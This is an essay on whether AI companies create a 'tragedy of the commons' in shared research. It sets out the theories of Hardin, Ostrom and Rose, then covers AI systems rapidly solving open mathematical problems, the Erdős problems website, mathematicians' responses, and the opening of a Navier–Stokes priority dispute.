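# AI Companies and the Tragedy of the Commons in Shared Research

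## What a commons is and how shared knowledge can be harmed

A commons is a resource that many people may use and no single user owns, with or without agreed rules. Village pastures and fishing grounds are textbook examples. Researchers, programmers and volunteers have created others, including archives of scientific papers, lists of unsolved problems, software that anyone may copy, an encyclopedia, and websites where strangers answer one another's questions. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use all of these, largely as training data, which is the text, code and other material from which an AI model learns. Some contributors say they have less reason to continue, and critics fear what ecologists call a "tragedy of the commons".

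The "tragedy of the commons" is the theory that people who freely share a resource will ruin it through overuse, even though none of them wants it ruined. It is doubtful that this theory fits shared research, since using a theorem does not use it up. The word "commons" is also imprecise. Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2017) note in *Knowledge Commons* that writers have attached it to all sorts of ideologies and institutions for rhetorical effect.

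### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable when someone can keep people out of it at reasonable cost. Both properties come in degrees. For some time economists used only two classes, private goods (rival and excludable) and public goods (neither). The full scheme of four classes dates from the 1970s, according to Hess and Ostrom's *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003). Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, received the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on commons.

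| Type of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Example from research | Usual trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A box of reagents that one laboratory buys | Little, since the owner bears the cost of use |
| Toll good, or club good | No | Yes | A journal behind a subscription | People stay out whom the supplier could serve at almost no cost |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | Hardly | The servers of a free archive of papers | Overuse and neglect |
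| Public good | No | Hardly | A published theorem | Too little supply |

A good's class in the table can change. A paper on an open website is a public good, but it becomes a toll good once it moves behind a login. Common-pool resources are awkward because they combine two problems. It is hard to keep people out, so everyone is tempted to leave the upkeep to somebody else, and the good is rival, so each person's use interferes with everyone else's.

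### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the theory famous with *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), published in the journal *Science*. The paper was about human population growth. Hardin took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, who had used it in 1833.

Under the heading *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, Hardin imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a field open to all. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling the animal, a gain Hardin put at "nearly +1". All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, but the field is limited.

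Suppose that ten herders share a field, and that one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains 10 and loses 2, ending up 8 ahead. The other nine lose 2 each, so the group as a whole is 10 worse off. Each herder gains 8 by adding a cow, whatever the others do, so all ten add one. Each then earns 10 from the new cow but loses 20, a tenth of the 200 in total damage, and ends up 10 worse off despite having made the sensible choice.

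In general, if each of *n* users gains *b* by taking more and the total damage *c* is shared equally, a user will take more whenever *b* is larger than *c*/*n*, and the group loses whenever *c* is larger than *b*. The tragedy occurs when both are true, that is, when *b* < *c* < *nb*, which in the example means any damage between 10 and 100. (Hardin's own figures, nearly +1 against −1 in total, leave the group roughly level on each animal, so his argument must also assume that the damage outgrows the gain.) With a single owner, *n* is 1 and the range vanishes, because the person who takes also bears all the damage. This reasoning leads to the two remedies that people usually draw from the article, private ownership and state control. Hardin later summed up his own advice as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

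The argument depends on *c*. While the herd is small, the grass grows back and *c* is close to zero, so an open field does no harm, as Hardin acknowledged. If the good is not rival at all, *c* stays at zero no matter how many people use it.

### Ostrom's reply

Hardin describes a pasture where anyone may graze any number of animals and the users never talk to each other. Hess and Ostrom object that he wrote as if every jointly owned pasture were like that. They distinguish open access, where nobody has the right to keep anyone out, from common property, where a defined group shares a resource and may exclude outsiders. Many real pastures, forests and fisheries are common property. Some became open access only after governments nationalised them, cancelled the rules that villagers had enforced, and then lacked the money and staff to enforce their own.

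Theorists doubted that users of a commons could govern themselves, because writing and policing rules is tiresome work that benefits even those who do none of it. They expected people who could not stop overgrazing to fail to organise against it too. Ostrom and her colleagues tested this by screening more than 500 case studies for ones with enough detail to compare. Among 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation at all. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Because these are documented cases, not a random sample, the counts cannot show how likely a given group is to succeed, but they do refute the claim that success is impossible.

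Ostrom also recreated the dilemma in the laboratory with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight players divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a common pool whose return depended on what everyone put in. If each player did the best they could given the others' choices, theory predicted 64 tokens in the pool, but a total of 36 would have earned the players considerably more. Players who could not communicate did even worse than predicted. When the experimenters let them talk, they put fewer tokens in the pool and earned more. So Hardin's account does hold for strangers who cannot bargain, which is roughly the position of volunteers on a question-and-answer site and the engineers who collect its pages.

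Ostrom gave up looking for particular rules that all long-lived systems share, and instead identified more general regularities, which she called design principles. In these systems, it is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is a quick, inexpensive way to settle disputes. Governments let the users make their own rules. Where a resource is part of a larger system, there are several nested layers of governance. A later review of more than 100 studies of these principles found that about two-thirds supported them.

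In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Hardin conceded that his most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He argued that a managed commons might work or fail depending on the details, but that an unmanaged one would inevitably be ruined under scarcity.

Ostrom drew her principles from studying shared resources such as fish, water and timber. Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* describes the use of these principles for digital goods, which people can reuse without limit, as an open question. The obvious difficulty is the principle of clear boundaries, because an open archive is meant for everyone.

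### Copying leaves the paper intact

The main objection to applying the tragedy of the commons to knowledge is that knowledge, unlike grass, is not used up when people share it. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) class scientific knowledge as a public good, alongside public radio and world peace, in *The Drama of the Commons*, a volume that Ostrom helped to edit. As Peter Levine recalls in a chapter on the knowledge commons, Thomas Jefferson argued two centuries earlier that sharing an idea teaches the recipient something without reducing what the giver knows. The economist Rufus Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts that the comparison with physical commons is useful but insists on this difference.

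In *Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators*, the legal scholar Carol Rose (2003) identifies two practical arguments for private property in land: it prevents overuse, and it rewards the owner for investing. Only the investment argument applies to books and inventions, because people can copy them "without the slightest damage to the original". For these works, the *c* in the pasture example is zero, so the tragedy cannot begin.

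Too few people can end up supplying a public good. Suppose that a scientist could tidy up and publish a data set with effort they value at 10, and that ten laboratories, including the scientist's own, would each gain 2 from it. The total gain would be 20, twice the value of the effort. But the scientist's own laboratory would gain only 2, so a scientist who considered only that gain would not publish the data. The scientist would bear all the effort and share the gain, whereas someone who overuses a common pasture keeps the gain and shares the damage.

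One reason scientists publish their data is that they get things such as credit, citations, jobs and the goodwill of colleagues in return. If these are worth 9, the scientist now gives up 10, gets back 11, and shares. If something cuts the credit from 9 to 7, the return drops to 9, the scientist doesn't share, and the other nine laboratories lose benefits worth 18. A company could therefore harm a body of knowledge merely by using it, without damaging any existing data. Unlike the harm to the pasture, this happens only if the company's use reduces what contributors get back and contributors respond to the reduction. Some people would publish for nothing, and for them a smaller return changes little.

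Rose had gone further in an earlier article, *The Comedy of the Commons* (1986), arguing that some resources gain value as more people use them. The title uses "comedy" in the classical sense of a story that ends well. Her example, as retold by the environmental magazine *Alternatives Journal*, was a community dance, where every new dancer adds to the fun and to the possible moves. Roads and telephone networks work in a similar way. Traffic wears out a road, but in Rose's account the costs of crowding grow in proportion to use, while the gains from trade and contact grow much faster. Ideas seem the best example, since people develop their own by encountering those of others.

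Rose's argument has conditions that its admirers sometimes leave out. Harbours and highways stay useful because their users follow customs, and once they become busy, someone has to put up traffic lights and pay for repairs. She compared such places to a park rather than a wilderness. She also thought open roads make sense only alongside private property, which gives travellers something to trade.

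A resource can also go to waste when many owners each have the right to exclude the others, because no one can get all the permissions needed to use it. In a 1998 article in *Science*, the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg feared that patents on early-stage discoveries were creating such an "anticommons" in biomedical research. Suppose that a new drug would be worth 100 to its developer and relies on twelve patented research tools, and that each patent holder asks for 10. Each price sounds moderate, but together they come to 120, so nobody makes the drug.

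Their forecast has mostly not come true. *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, a review written nearly sixteen years later, examined changes in patent law, public funding and surveys of researchers, and concluded that the expected anticommons "has not materialized significantly". The logic still holds where permissions are hard to gather, but the review's findings are a reason for caution in predicting that restrictions will stifle research.

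### The framing reaches generative AI

Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a technology governance group, were among the first to apply these ideas to generative AI. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), published less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, they argued that developers depend on a digital commons and may also degrade it. They used the term for both the information people share online, such as Wikipedia, public code and discussion forums, and the infrastructure that supports it, from cables and standards bodies to open-source software libraries. Developers profit from this commons, they wrote, but no process exists for returning part of the value to the people who made it.

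Huang and Siddarth described several ways AI models might damage the commons. Models can fill the web with text faster than people can, and some of it is wrong in ways readers will miss. People who get their answers from a model may never visit the site the answers came from, and so may never begin to contribute to it, a pattern earlier researchers had named the "paradox of reuse". Others may keep their work to themselves for fear that a machine will replace them or use the work without attribution. As remedies, Huang and Siddarth proposed that companies disclose their training data, jointly fund independent monitoring and contribute good data of their own, and that communities that supply data for refining a model own a share in it.

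The paper was a set of hypotheses, and Huang and Siddarth said that hardly anyone had yet studied these effects in generative models. They also contradict themselves by defining commons as resources that are rival and hard to close off, then praising digital goods for being non-rivalrous. Much of the later argument has the same problem. For instance, they cite a forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, but "run out" can only mean that models would have been trained on all of it, and the text would still be there for other readers.

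*Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, a March 2024 symposium essay by the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, treats data as non-rival, though law and technology can make them excludable. She compares Ostrom's followers, who look for a defined group with the right to keep others out, with Rose and the scholars of the open internet, who prefer resources that everyone may use on the same terms. Botero Arcila argues that the preference for openness assumes wide use produces enough benefit to outweigh crowding and pollution. If generative AI clogs or contaminates the supply of information, that assumption fails and governments have grounds to step in, though they would have to weigh that against the wish to let an industry develop. She leaves open whether this is happening and calls for empirical research. She also cites a dissenting author, Ian Bogost, who counts it among the pleasures of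 authorship that other people will use one's work in unpredictable ways.

Some people who worry about damage to shared resources reject the label "tragedy of the commons." Conffab's *Wait, not like that* (2025), a short opinion piece about an essay by the writer Molly White, calls Hardin's idea self-serving and says it rarely receives even basic criticism. But the piece endorses White's charge that large technology companies rely on Wikipedia and open-source software while making both harder to sustain. It separates two claims that people tend to confuse, that shared resources destroy themselves and that particular companies are damaging particular resources.

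### Four kinds of harm

Hess and Ostrom divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. An idea is the content, and one person's use takes nothing from it, though its holder can keep it secret. An artifact is a thing that carries ideas, such as an article, a database or a web page, and many people can use a digital one at once. A facility, such as a library or an online archive, stores artifacts and makes them available, and it decays if nobody maintains it. Four kinds of harm remain possible, and they affect different parts of shared knowledge.

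**Depletion** is the using up of a rival part of a resource faster than it is renewed. This is the case Hardin described. Ideas and digital files cannot be depleted, so depletion can occur only where something scarce is tied to the knowledge. A possible example is the stock of open problems (stated research questions with no known answer), because only one person or team can be the first to solve each one.

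**Overload** is demand beyond what servers, maintainers or reviewers can handle. Facilities and the people who run them are rival resources, because time spent on one request or worthless submission is unavailable for others. Much of what writers call pollution is overload, because people have to spend time sorting bad text from good. Unlike depletion, overload usually ends when demand drops or somebody pays for more capacity.

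**Loss of contributions** occurs when people contribute less because they get less in return, as with the data set in the drawer. It is called withholding when people deliberately keep back work they would otherwise have shared. Public goods are most prone to this harm, which is also the hardest to prove. Contributions can fall for many reasons, and people who complain about AI companies may not have decided to stop contributing. Even a real fall may partly reflect saved effort, if people no longer ask in public what a machine now tells them, although the public record then stops growing.

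**Enclosure** is the closing of a previously open resource by law, contract, payment or technical barrier. In 2003, Hess and Ostrom observed it in libraries, which were losing parts of their collections to publishers' licences. Rose noticed that openness itself can lead to enclosure. Better roads joined England's local markets into a national one, which encouraged farmers to specialise and landowners to fence the common fields. She suspected that the internet was having a similar effect on works that had needed no protection while copying was difficult. Website owners who now restrict crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, fit this pattern. They may be defending a commons or closing one, and often they do both, because a barrier against a company can also stop a student.

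One harm can lead to another. An archive whose servers are overloaded may require a login, and a researcher who expects no credit may put a notebook behind one too. For each case that follows, the questions are what is scarce, who takes it, who supplies it, whether the suppliers have held back, and what rule exists or has been proposed. Hardin's description fits only where the scarce thing is rival and nobody manages it.

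## Open mathematical problems as a resource that can run out

For more than three centuries, anyone could work on Fermat's last theorem without permission, and one person's attempt didn't hinder another's. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and nobody else can now be first, so an open problem is partly rival. Mathematicians have always used up problems this way, but few worried because work on old problems kept producing new ones. In 2026, AI systems began solving dozens of well-known problems, and some mathematicians now doubt that new ones can be found as quickly.

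### Tao's argument

On 8 September 2026, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao described the good open problems in mathematics as a collection "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and warned that they could become scarce (Tao, 2026).

He acknowledged that there are infinitely many questions to ask, but compared the shortage of good ones to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, but finding it would teach nobody anything. A good problem promises insight or a connection to other questions. It is also hard enough that mathematicians learn something by trying it with existing techniques, but not so hard that they get nowhere.

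Mathematicians mostly find out how hard a problem is by failing to solve it. *About FrontierMath*, a guide to a set of open problems that the research group Epoch AI collected for testing AI, quotes a mathematician who reasons that the problems are probably at least somewhat difficult because people have studied all of them seriously. The same mathematician warns that the profession has often misjudged difficulty and learned of the mistake when somebody found a short, elegant proof. A record of failed attempts is thus part of what makes a problem good. If a problem has resisted capable people for ten years, it takes another ten years to produce a replacement with the same record.

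AI tools interfere with that record. Tao (2026) wrote that in many areas they have flattened the "difficulty landscape", the pattern of easier and harder questions that used to show researchers where a promising new problem might lie. A new pattern could replace it if it were clear which problems AI can solve. Tao saw no such frontier, partly because the technology changes so quickly and partly because AI companies do not disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions. He concluded that promising problems are now the scarce resource, and added that even a rumour of someone's project can set off a rush of AI effort, which gives researchers a reason to keep their work secret.

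The last step concerns where problems come from. Two days later Tao (2026) wrote that mathematicians like to present their work as the pursuit of hard, definite targets, although much of its value comes from slow and playful exploration. An AI system without expert supervision can go straight to the target and solve the problem, but without the lessons, the collaborations and the "new targets located" by people who take the longer route.

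Open problems resemble Hardin's pasture because a company that solves a famous one keeps the publicity, while mathematicians as a whole bear any loss that follows. Unlike grazing, though, solving a problem can add to the stock of good problems as well as draw on it. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem closed one question and gave number theorists methods that they used on many others. Tao's argument depends on AI solutions adding less to the stock than human ones do, and the evidence from 2026 on this is mixed.

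In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days mathematicians were using related techniques to solve other important problems, and four of them later disproved a version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of sets of numbers. So an AI proof can open up new work. But OpenAI had published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians checked it, commented on it and simplified it, so people had already done some of the slow work that Tao fears will disappear.

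Tao's proposed remedy is to insist on that work. He accepts that keeping AI away from chosen problems is not technically feasible, and instead wants mathematicians to label certain classes of problem "analysis-required", meaning that an answer without an account of how and why it works has a value close to zero or even below it. *AI接管数学解题* ("AI takes over mathematical problem-solving") (Zhao Bin, 2026), an essay that disagrees with Tao on much else, retells his comparison with food banks to explain how a gift can have negative value. Modern food banks do not accept everything. A box of expired food takes labour to sort, store and throw away, it may hurt someone if it slips through, and a warehouse full of inedible donations gives the impression that nobody is short of food. Likewise, an unexplained proof takes up experts' time and makes a question look finished when no one understands the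 answer.

The label would reduce the reward for producing an unexplained answer, the gain in Hardin's calculation, but not the damage the answer does. This might work among mathematicians, since they are a fairly small group and depend on one another's good opinion, and Ostrom's long-lived commons relied on similar pressures. A company that wants headlines and customers depends on that opinion much less. The label would deter it only if journalists and investors also learned to give unexplained answers less credit.

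### Counting what is left

Damon Binder has tried to measure how fast open problems are being solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on his blog *Defenses in Depth*, he ranked open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before his post of 2 December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, in 1984 and 2008. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal models.

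Mathematicians solved five of the ten most-mentioned problems between 1975 and 2025, and AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved another five since May. Of the top 300, 95 have been solved since May, compared with 177 in the previous 51 years. Each problem used to have about a 1% chance of being solved in any given year, and Binder estimates that the recent progress would have taken more than 25 years at the old rate.

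According to Binder's figures, an explicit counterexample settled one in five of the top-300 problems that AI has resolved, compared with one in four of those that people resolved over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds account for a third in both groups. These figures do not support the idea that AI systems favor easy results, such as a single counterexample that refutes a conjecture and teaches little.

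Solving another problem costs a company little, like adding another cow in the pasture example, which helps to explain the speed. For the nine ordinary problems with usable data, Binder estimates that computing cost an average of $110 per successful solution, and that translating a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check it, cost about $940. These figures exclude failed attempts, and he warns that they are highly uncertain because the companies release little of the relevant information. For comparison, he estimates that one mathematics paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time human research, which he considers optimistic for a problem of this rank.

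The count alone can't show how long the supply will last, because it doesn't include the number of good problems still open. Suppose that mathematics had 300 good problems in May 2026, that people had been solving about 3.5 a year (177 over 51 years), and that about 3.5 new ones matured each year. The stock would have stayed at 300. Solvers have now closed 95 in half a year, a pace of 190 a year, which would leave 205. At that pace, with no new problems, the rest would last about thirteen months.

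A milder assumption is that solvers close the same share of the remaining problems, 95 in every 300, each half-year. The outcome then depends on how many good new problems arrive.

| New good problems a year | Open after one more year | Open after two more years | Level at which the stock settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 45 | 0 |
| 3.5 (the old balance) | 99 | 49 | about 6 |
| 50 | 138 | 106 | about 79 |
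| 190 | 256 | 279 | 300 |

The stock of open problems settles at the level where new problems arrive as fast as existing ones are solved. At the old arrival rate and the new solving rate, that level is about six problems. Keeping the stock at 300 would take 190 good new problems a year, about 54 times the old arrival rate.

Nobody has measured how fast good problems are renewed. The renewal figure of 3.5 assumes that the stock was steady before 2026, and it may have been growing. Binder's method could not easily measure the renewal rate. Whenever someone solves one of the 300 most-mentioned open problems, another moves up, so the list always has 300 entries, and the ranking does not show whether the new entry is as fruitful as the one it replaced. A problem posed last month has hardly any mentions, however good it is. Mentions also reflect how much attention a problem has had, not how much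 mathematicians could still learn from it.

A whole field can run out of open problems, at least for a time. Binder's example is invariant theory, the study of algebraic expressions that stay the same under certain changes of variables. The field went quiet after David Hilbert solved its central problems around 1890, and geometers revived it in the 1960s by asking different questions.

Tao has since put limits on the claim. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) wrote that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and that the frontier will always expand because the difficulty of problems has no upper limit. He argued that counting solved problems was a fair way to judge the health of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but that chasing the count does harm now that they are abundant. On that view, mathematics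 will not run out of problems, but it may well run out of the ones people had spent decades getting to know.

### The Erdős problems website

Those decades of acquaintance are easiest to see in one collection, the Erdős problems. Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of problems scattered through his papers and letters, often with cash prizes ranging from $10 to several thousand dollars. In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began gathering them into a list for his own use and put it online as erdosproblems.com. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He hoped that modern methods would solve the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

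Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom added a comment section to the list in August 2025, when it had nearly 1,000 problems. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and never quite finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on Problem 1102. A stranger who turned out to be Tao objected, but after some debate he conceded that the proof worked.

Hobbyists were the first to use AI on the site's problems. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, began giving batches of problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728 for which nobody could find a precedent. Bloom was surprised that most of the early results came from amateurs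 and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were also paying attention to the site.

The companies valued the list because somebody had already collected the problems. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told the magazine that the laboratories realised a single open repository could serve as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. In January 2026 a team of 24 led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini, Google's AI model, to go through 700 entries that Bloom had marked "open". Gemini addressed thirteen, nine of which already had forgotten solutions in the literature. The other four solutions were new. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI's unit distance result followed on 20 May, and on 1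 August the company announced solutions to three more of Erdős's problems.

The January figures are evidence against a simple account of depletion. The thirteen problems were less than 2% of the 700, and nine of them had already been solved years before. Recovering those lost solutions does not harm the stock of open problems, and it helps anyone who was about to spend a month on an answered question. At the time of the article, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

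The volunteers' experiences have differed. Noga Alon of Princeton, who puts his own lifetime total of solved Erdős problems at a few dozen, has stopped trying because, once AI started to solve them, "there is no point anymore". Tao has stepped away from the site to focus on his own work. Van Doorn is enjoying himself. He credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers, and he rewrites its proofs in simpler and more general form. He used to struggle alone but now gets messages from people who want to work with him. Price says that he cannot verify the solutions he obtains, but he is a coauthor, with Tao and Lichtman, of a paper on Problem 1196.

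Alon's decision means losing contributions from exactly the sort of person Tao expects to find the next problems. But Alon is only one mathematician, and he thinks that many, perhaps most, good mathematicians will use AI. Bloom complains about overload. People with little training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system wrote and checked the proof and wrote the text, and he doubts that any human will read them. These papers are examples of what Tao calls expired food, most of which comes from enthusiasts.

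### The medallists' declaration and its critics

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the medallists wrote that mathematics exists to advance the "conceptual understanding and insight" of the people who practise it, and that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers that culture. They presented the case as an early example of what other scientific and creative professions will face. The same week, a group of mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics. A broader appeal, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), had come out in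 June, backed by the International Mathematical Union.

More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' text by 16 September. Tim Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, had not signed it, and the next day he published a post explaining why. He was familiar with AI's mathematical abilities, and had written in May that he would have recommended OpenAI's unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

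Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that the idea of understanding has always been changing. Mathematicians already rely on computer proofs and on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and they routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. He argues that if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine, mathematicians have learned something about the problem. He compares this to finding longitude at sea, which once took enormous effort and earned great prizes, and which people now do by satellite with no regret.

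The sailors in this comparison only wanted to know where they were, so a device that showed their position gave them all they needed. According to Tao, most mathematical answers are of little use by themselves, and a problem matters for what people discover while solving it. Nguyen is right about results that other people simply want to apply, but his argument is weaker for a conjecture whose truth or falsity changes nothing outside the field, as with many of Erdős's problems.

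The second reply is harder for the signatories to dismiss. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why mathematicians have never rewarded one another for it. Hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. He writes that it is strange for a profession that has rewarded output for decades to blame machines for producing so much of it. He finds it naive to complain that companies have other goals, since nobody had reason to expect otherwise. He also questions the assumption that AI will become superb at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways.

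Doğan's point applies to the shared stock of open problems. Priority, the credit for being first, is rival because mathematicians chose to give it to one person or team, and they could give credit differently. A department that hired people for explaining known theorems well would make its members less dependent on unsolved ones. "Analysis-required" has a similar purpose, but Tao aims it mainly at people who submit answers, while Doğan would start with those who hire.

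Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion after OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) called the papers atrociously written, careless about attribution and in some cases wrong, though he found tremendous ideas in them. He advised colleagues to focus on hiring, publishing and training, which they control, rather than on the behaviour of trillion-dollar companies. He was not very worried about running out of problems. The papers had made little progress on the main questions of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with the study of symmetry. He wrote that solving all of those questions would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

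Calegari's comparison assumes that people will keep asking new questions. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, is less sure. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) recalls a student who came to her office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and said they needed therapy. Another told her they no longer felt like putting in any effort because models could do everything from a prompt. Her own generation could not look up the answers, and she thinks years of struggling with problems among friends made them love the work. Two conversations don't establish a trend, and figures on how many students give up mathematics would take years to collect. If the effect is real, though, it would reduce the supply of good problems more surely than solving them does, because fewer people would be finding new ones.

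### Who will pose the next problems

AI systems might find them instead. Zhao, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues this against Tao. He says that Tao still measures difficulty by where people get stuck and judges problems by the taste of a small circle of experts. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games and found better strategies than people had. Zhao suggests that human ideas about what makes a good problem may be equally narrow, in which case levelling the old landscape of problems may be no loss. In his version of the water comparison, AI can supply as much water as anyone likes, and people decide which of it to draw and what for. He calls that work curation and considers it no less valuable than enquiry.

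The Go example is weaker than it looks. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn which moves are better. Computers can similarly check mathematical proofs, which is one of the reasons Tao gives for AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But no comparable rule determines whether a question is worth asking. Mathematicians usually find that out years later, from what the question led to.

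AI could, however, more quickly establish the other part of a problem's credentials, its record of difficulty. If a strong system uses a lot of computation on a new question and fails, the question has such a record within days. Others can rely on it only if the failure is public, so Tao's complaint about undisclosed failures matters more for the supply of problems than it may seem to.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems published for AI systems to try, is close to a public record of AI attempts on such problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that announced successes show what AI can do, but not how many interesting problems it tried or could have tried. A fixed list supplies that number. The record became less complete on 27 June 2026, when Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, though it still shows partial progress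 and solutions.

The project also shows what it takes to replace a problem. The first release had 14, each with an explanation of why it matters and a program that checks proposed solutions. 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, carried the call for more problems. At least two professional mathematicians must have tried and failed to solve a proposed problem. A solution must be good enough for a standard specialist journal and somewhat likely to lead to further mathematics, and an ordinary laptop must be able to verify it in under an hour. Epoch AI pays the people whose proposals it accepts.

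Even with these conditions, it has withdrawn problems after publication because it judged that a solution to one would not merit publication on its own, that another was not notable enough, and that the checking programs for others would miss correct answers. Finding good problems is skilled work that fails fairly often, much as Tao says, and people will do it for money.

Epoch AI charges for access to the checking programs because, according to its *FrontierMath*, problems take a lot of labour to create and each solution leaves one fewer in the collection, so those who want to use the programs should help pay for new ones. Among these cases, this is the only arrangement in which the people who use up problems contribute to replacing them. It resembles Ostrom's principle that those who benefit more should also contribute more. It works because Epoch AI can withhold the programs, whereas a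 company can take a problem from Bloom's list without paying or even telling him.

Some people who pose open problems would be glad to see them solved. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, had been telling colleagues about two since at least 2015, one on designing rules for group decisions and the other on a simple kind of security game. When researchers at Google asked him for problems for a workshop on AI-driven research, he sent them in and also posted them publicly in *More on AI and math*, asking why only the workshop should have them. Before posting, he tried both on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It solved neither, but on the first it made about as much progress as he would have expected five years earlier from a very competent doctoral student in a week. Someone has since solved the main variant of the first problem, and Conitzer added a link to the solution at the top of his post.

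## The Navier–Stokes dispute between OpenAI and two mathematicians

In the summer of 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were partway towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem and had told few people about their work. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, heard a rumour connected with their progress and set about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that can use tools and message one another) to work on the problem. It had a proof within four days. Buckmaster says OpenAI then behaved badly towards the pair, and he has asked whether its model learned from drafts they had put into OpenAI's software. OpenAI denies that it saw their work.

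### The problem and the open route to it

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters rely on them, but nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or "blow-up". It would have to happen despite viscosity, the internal friction that tends to even out a fluid's motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the answer has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations ignore them.

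The institute's official wording has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that solutions always stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. C and D allow "forcing", an outside push on the fluid from something like gravity or a propeller. The force must be smooth, because an infinitely strong push could easily make a solution break down. The fluid's own motion has to cause the breakdown. According to Scientific American, many experts picture the problem without any force, so a proof of C would answer the question as written but not the one they had in mind.

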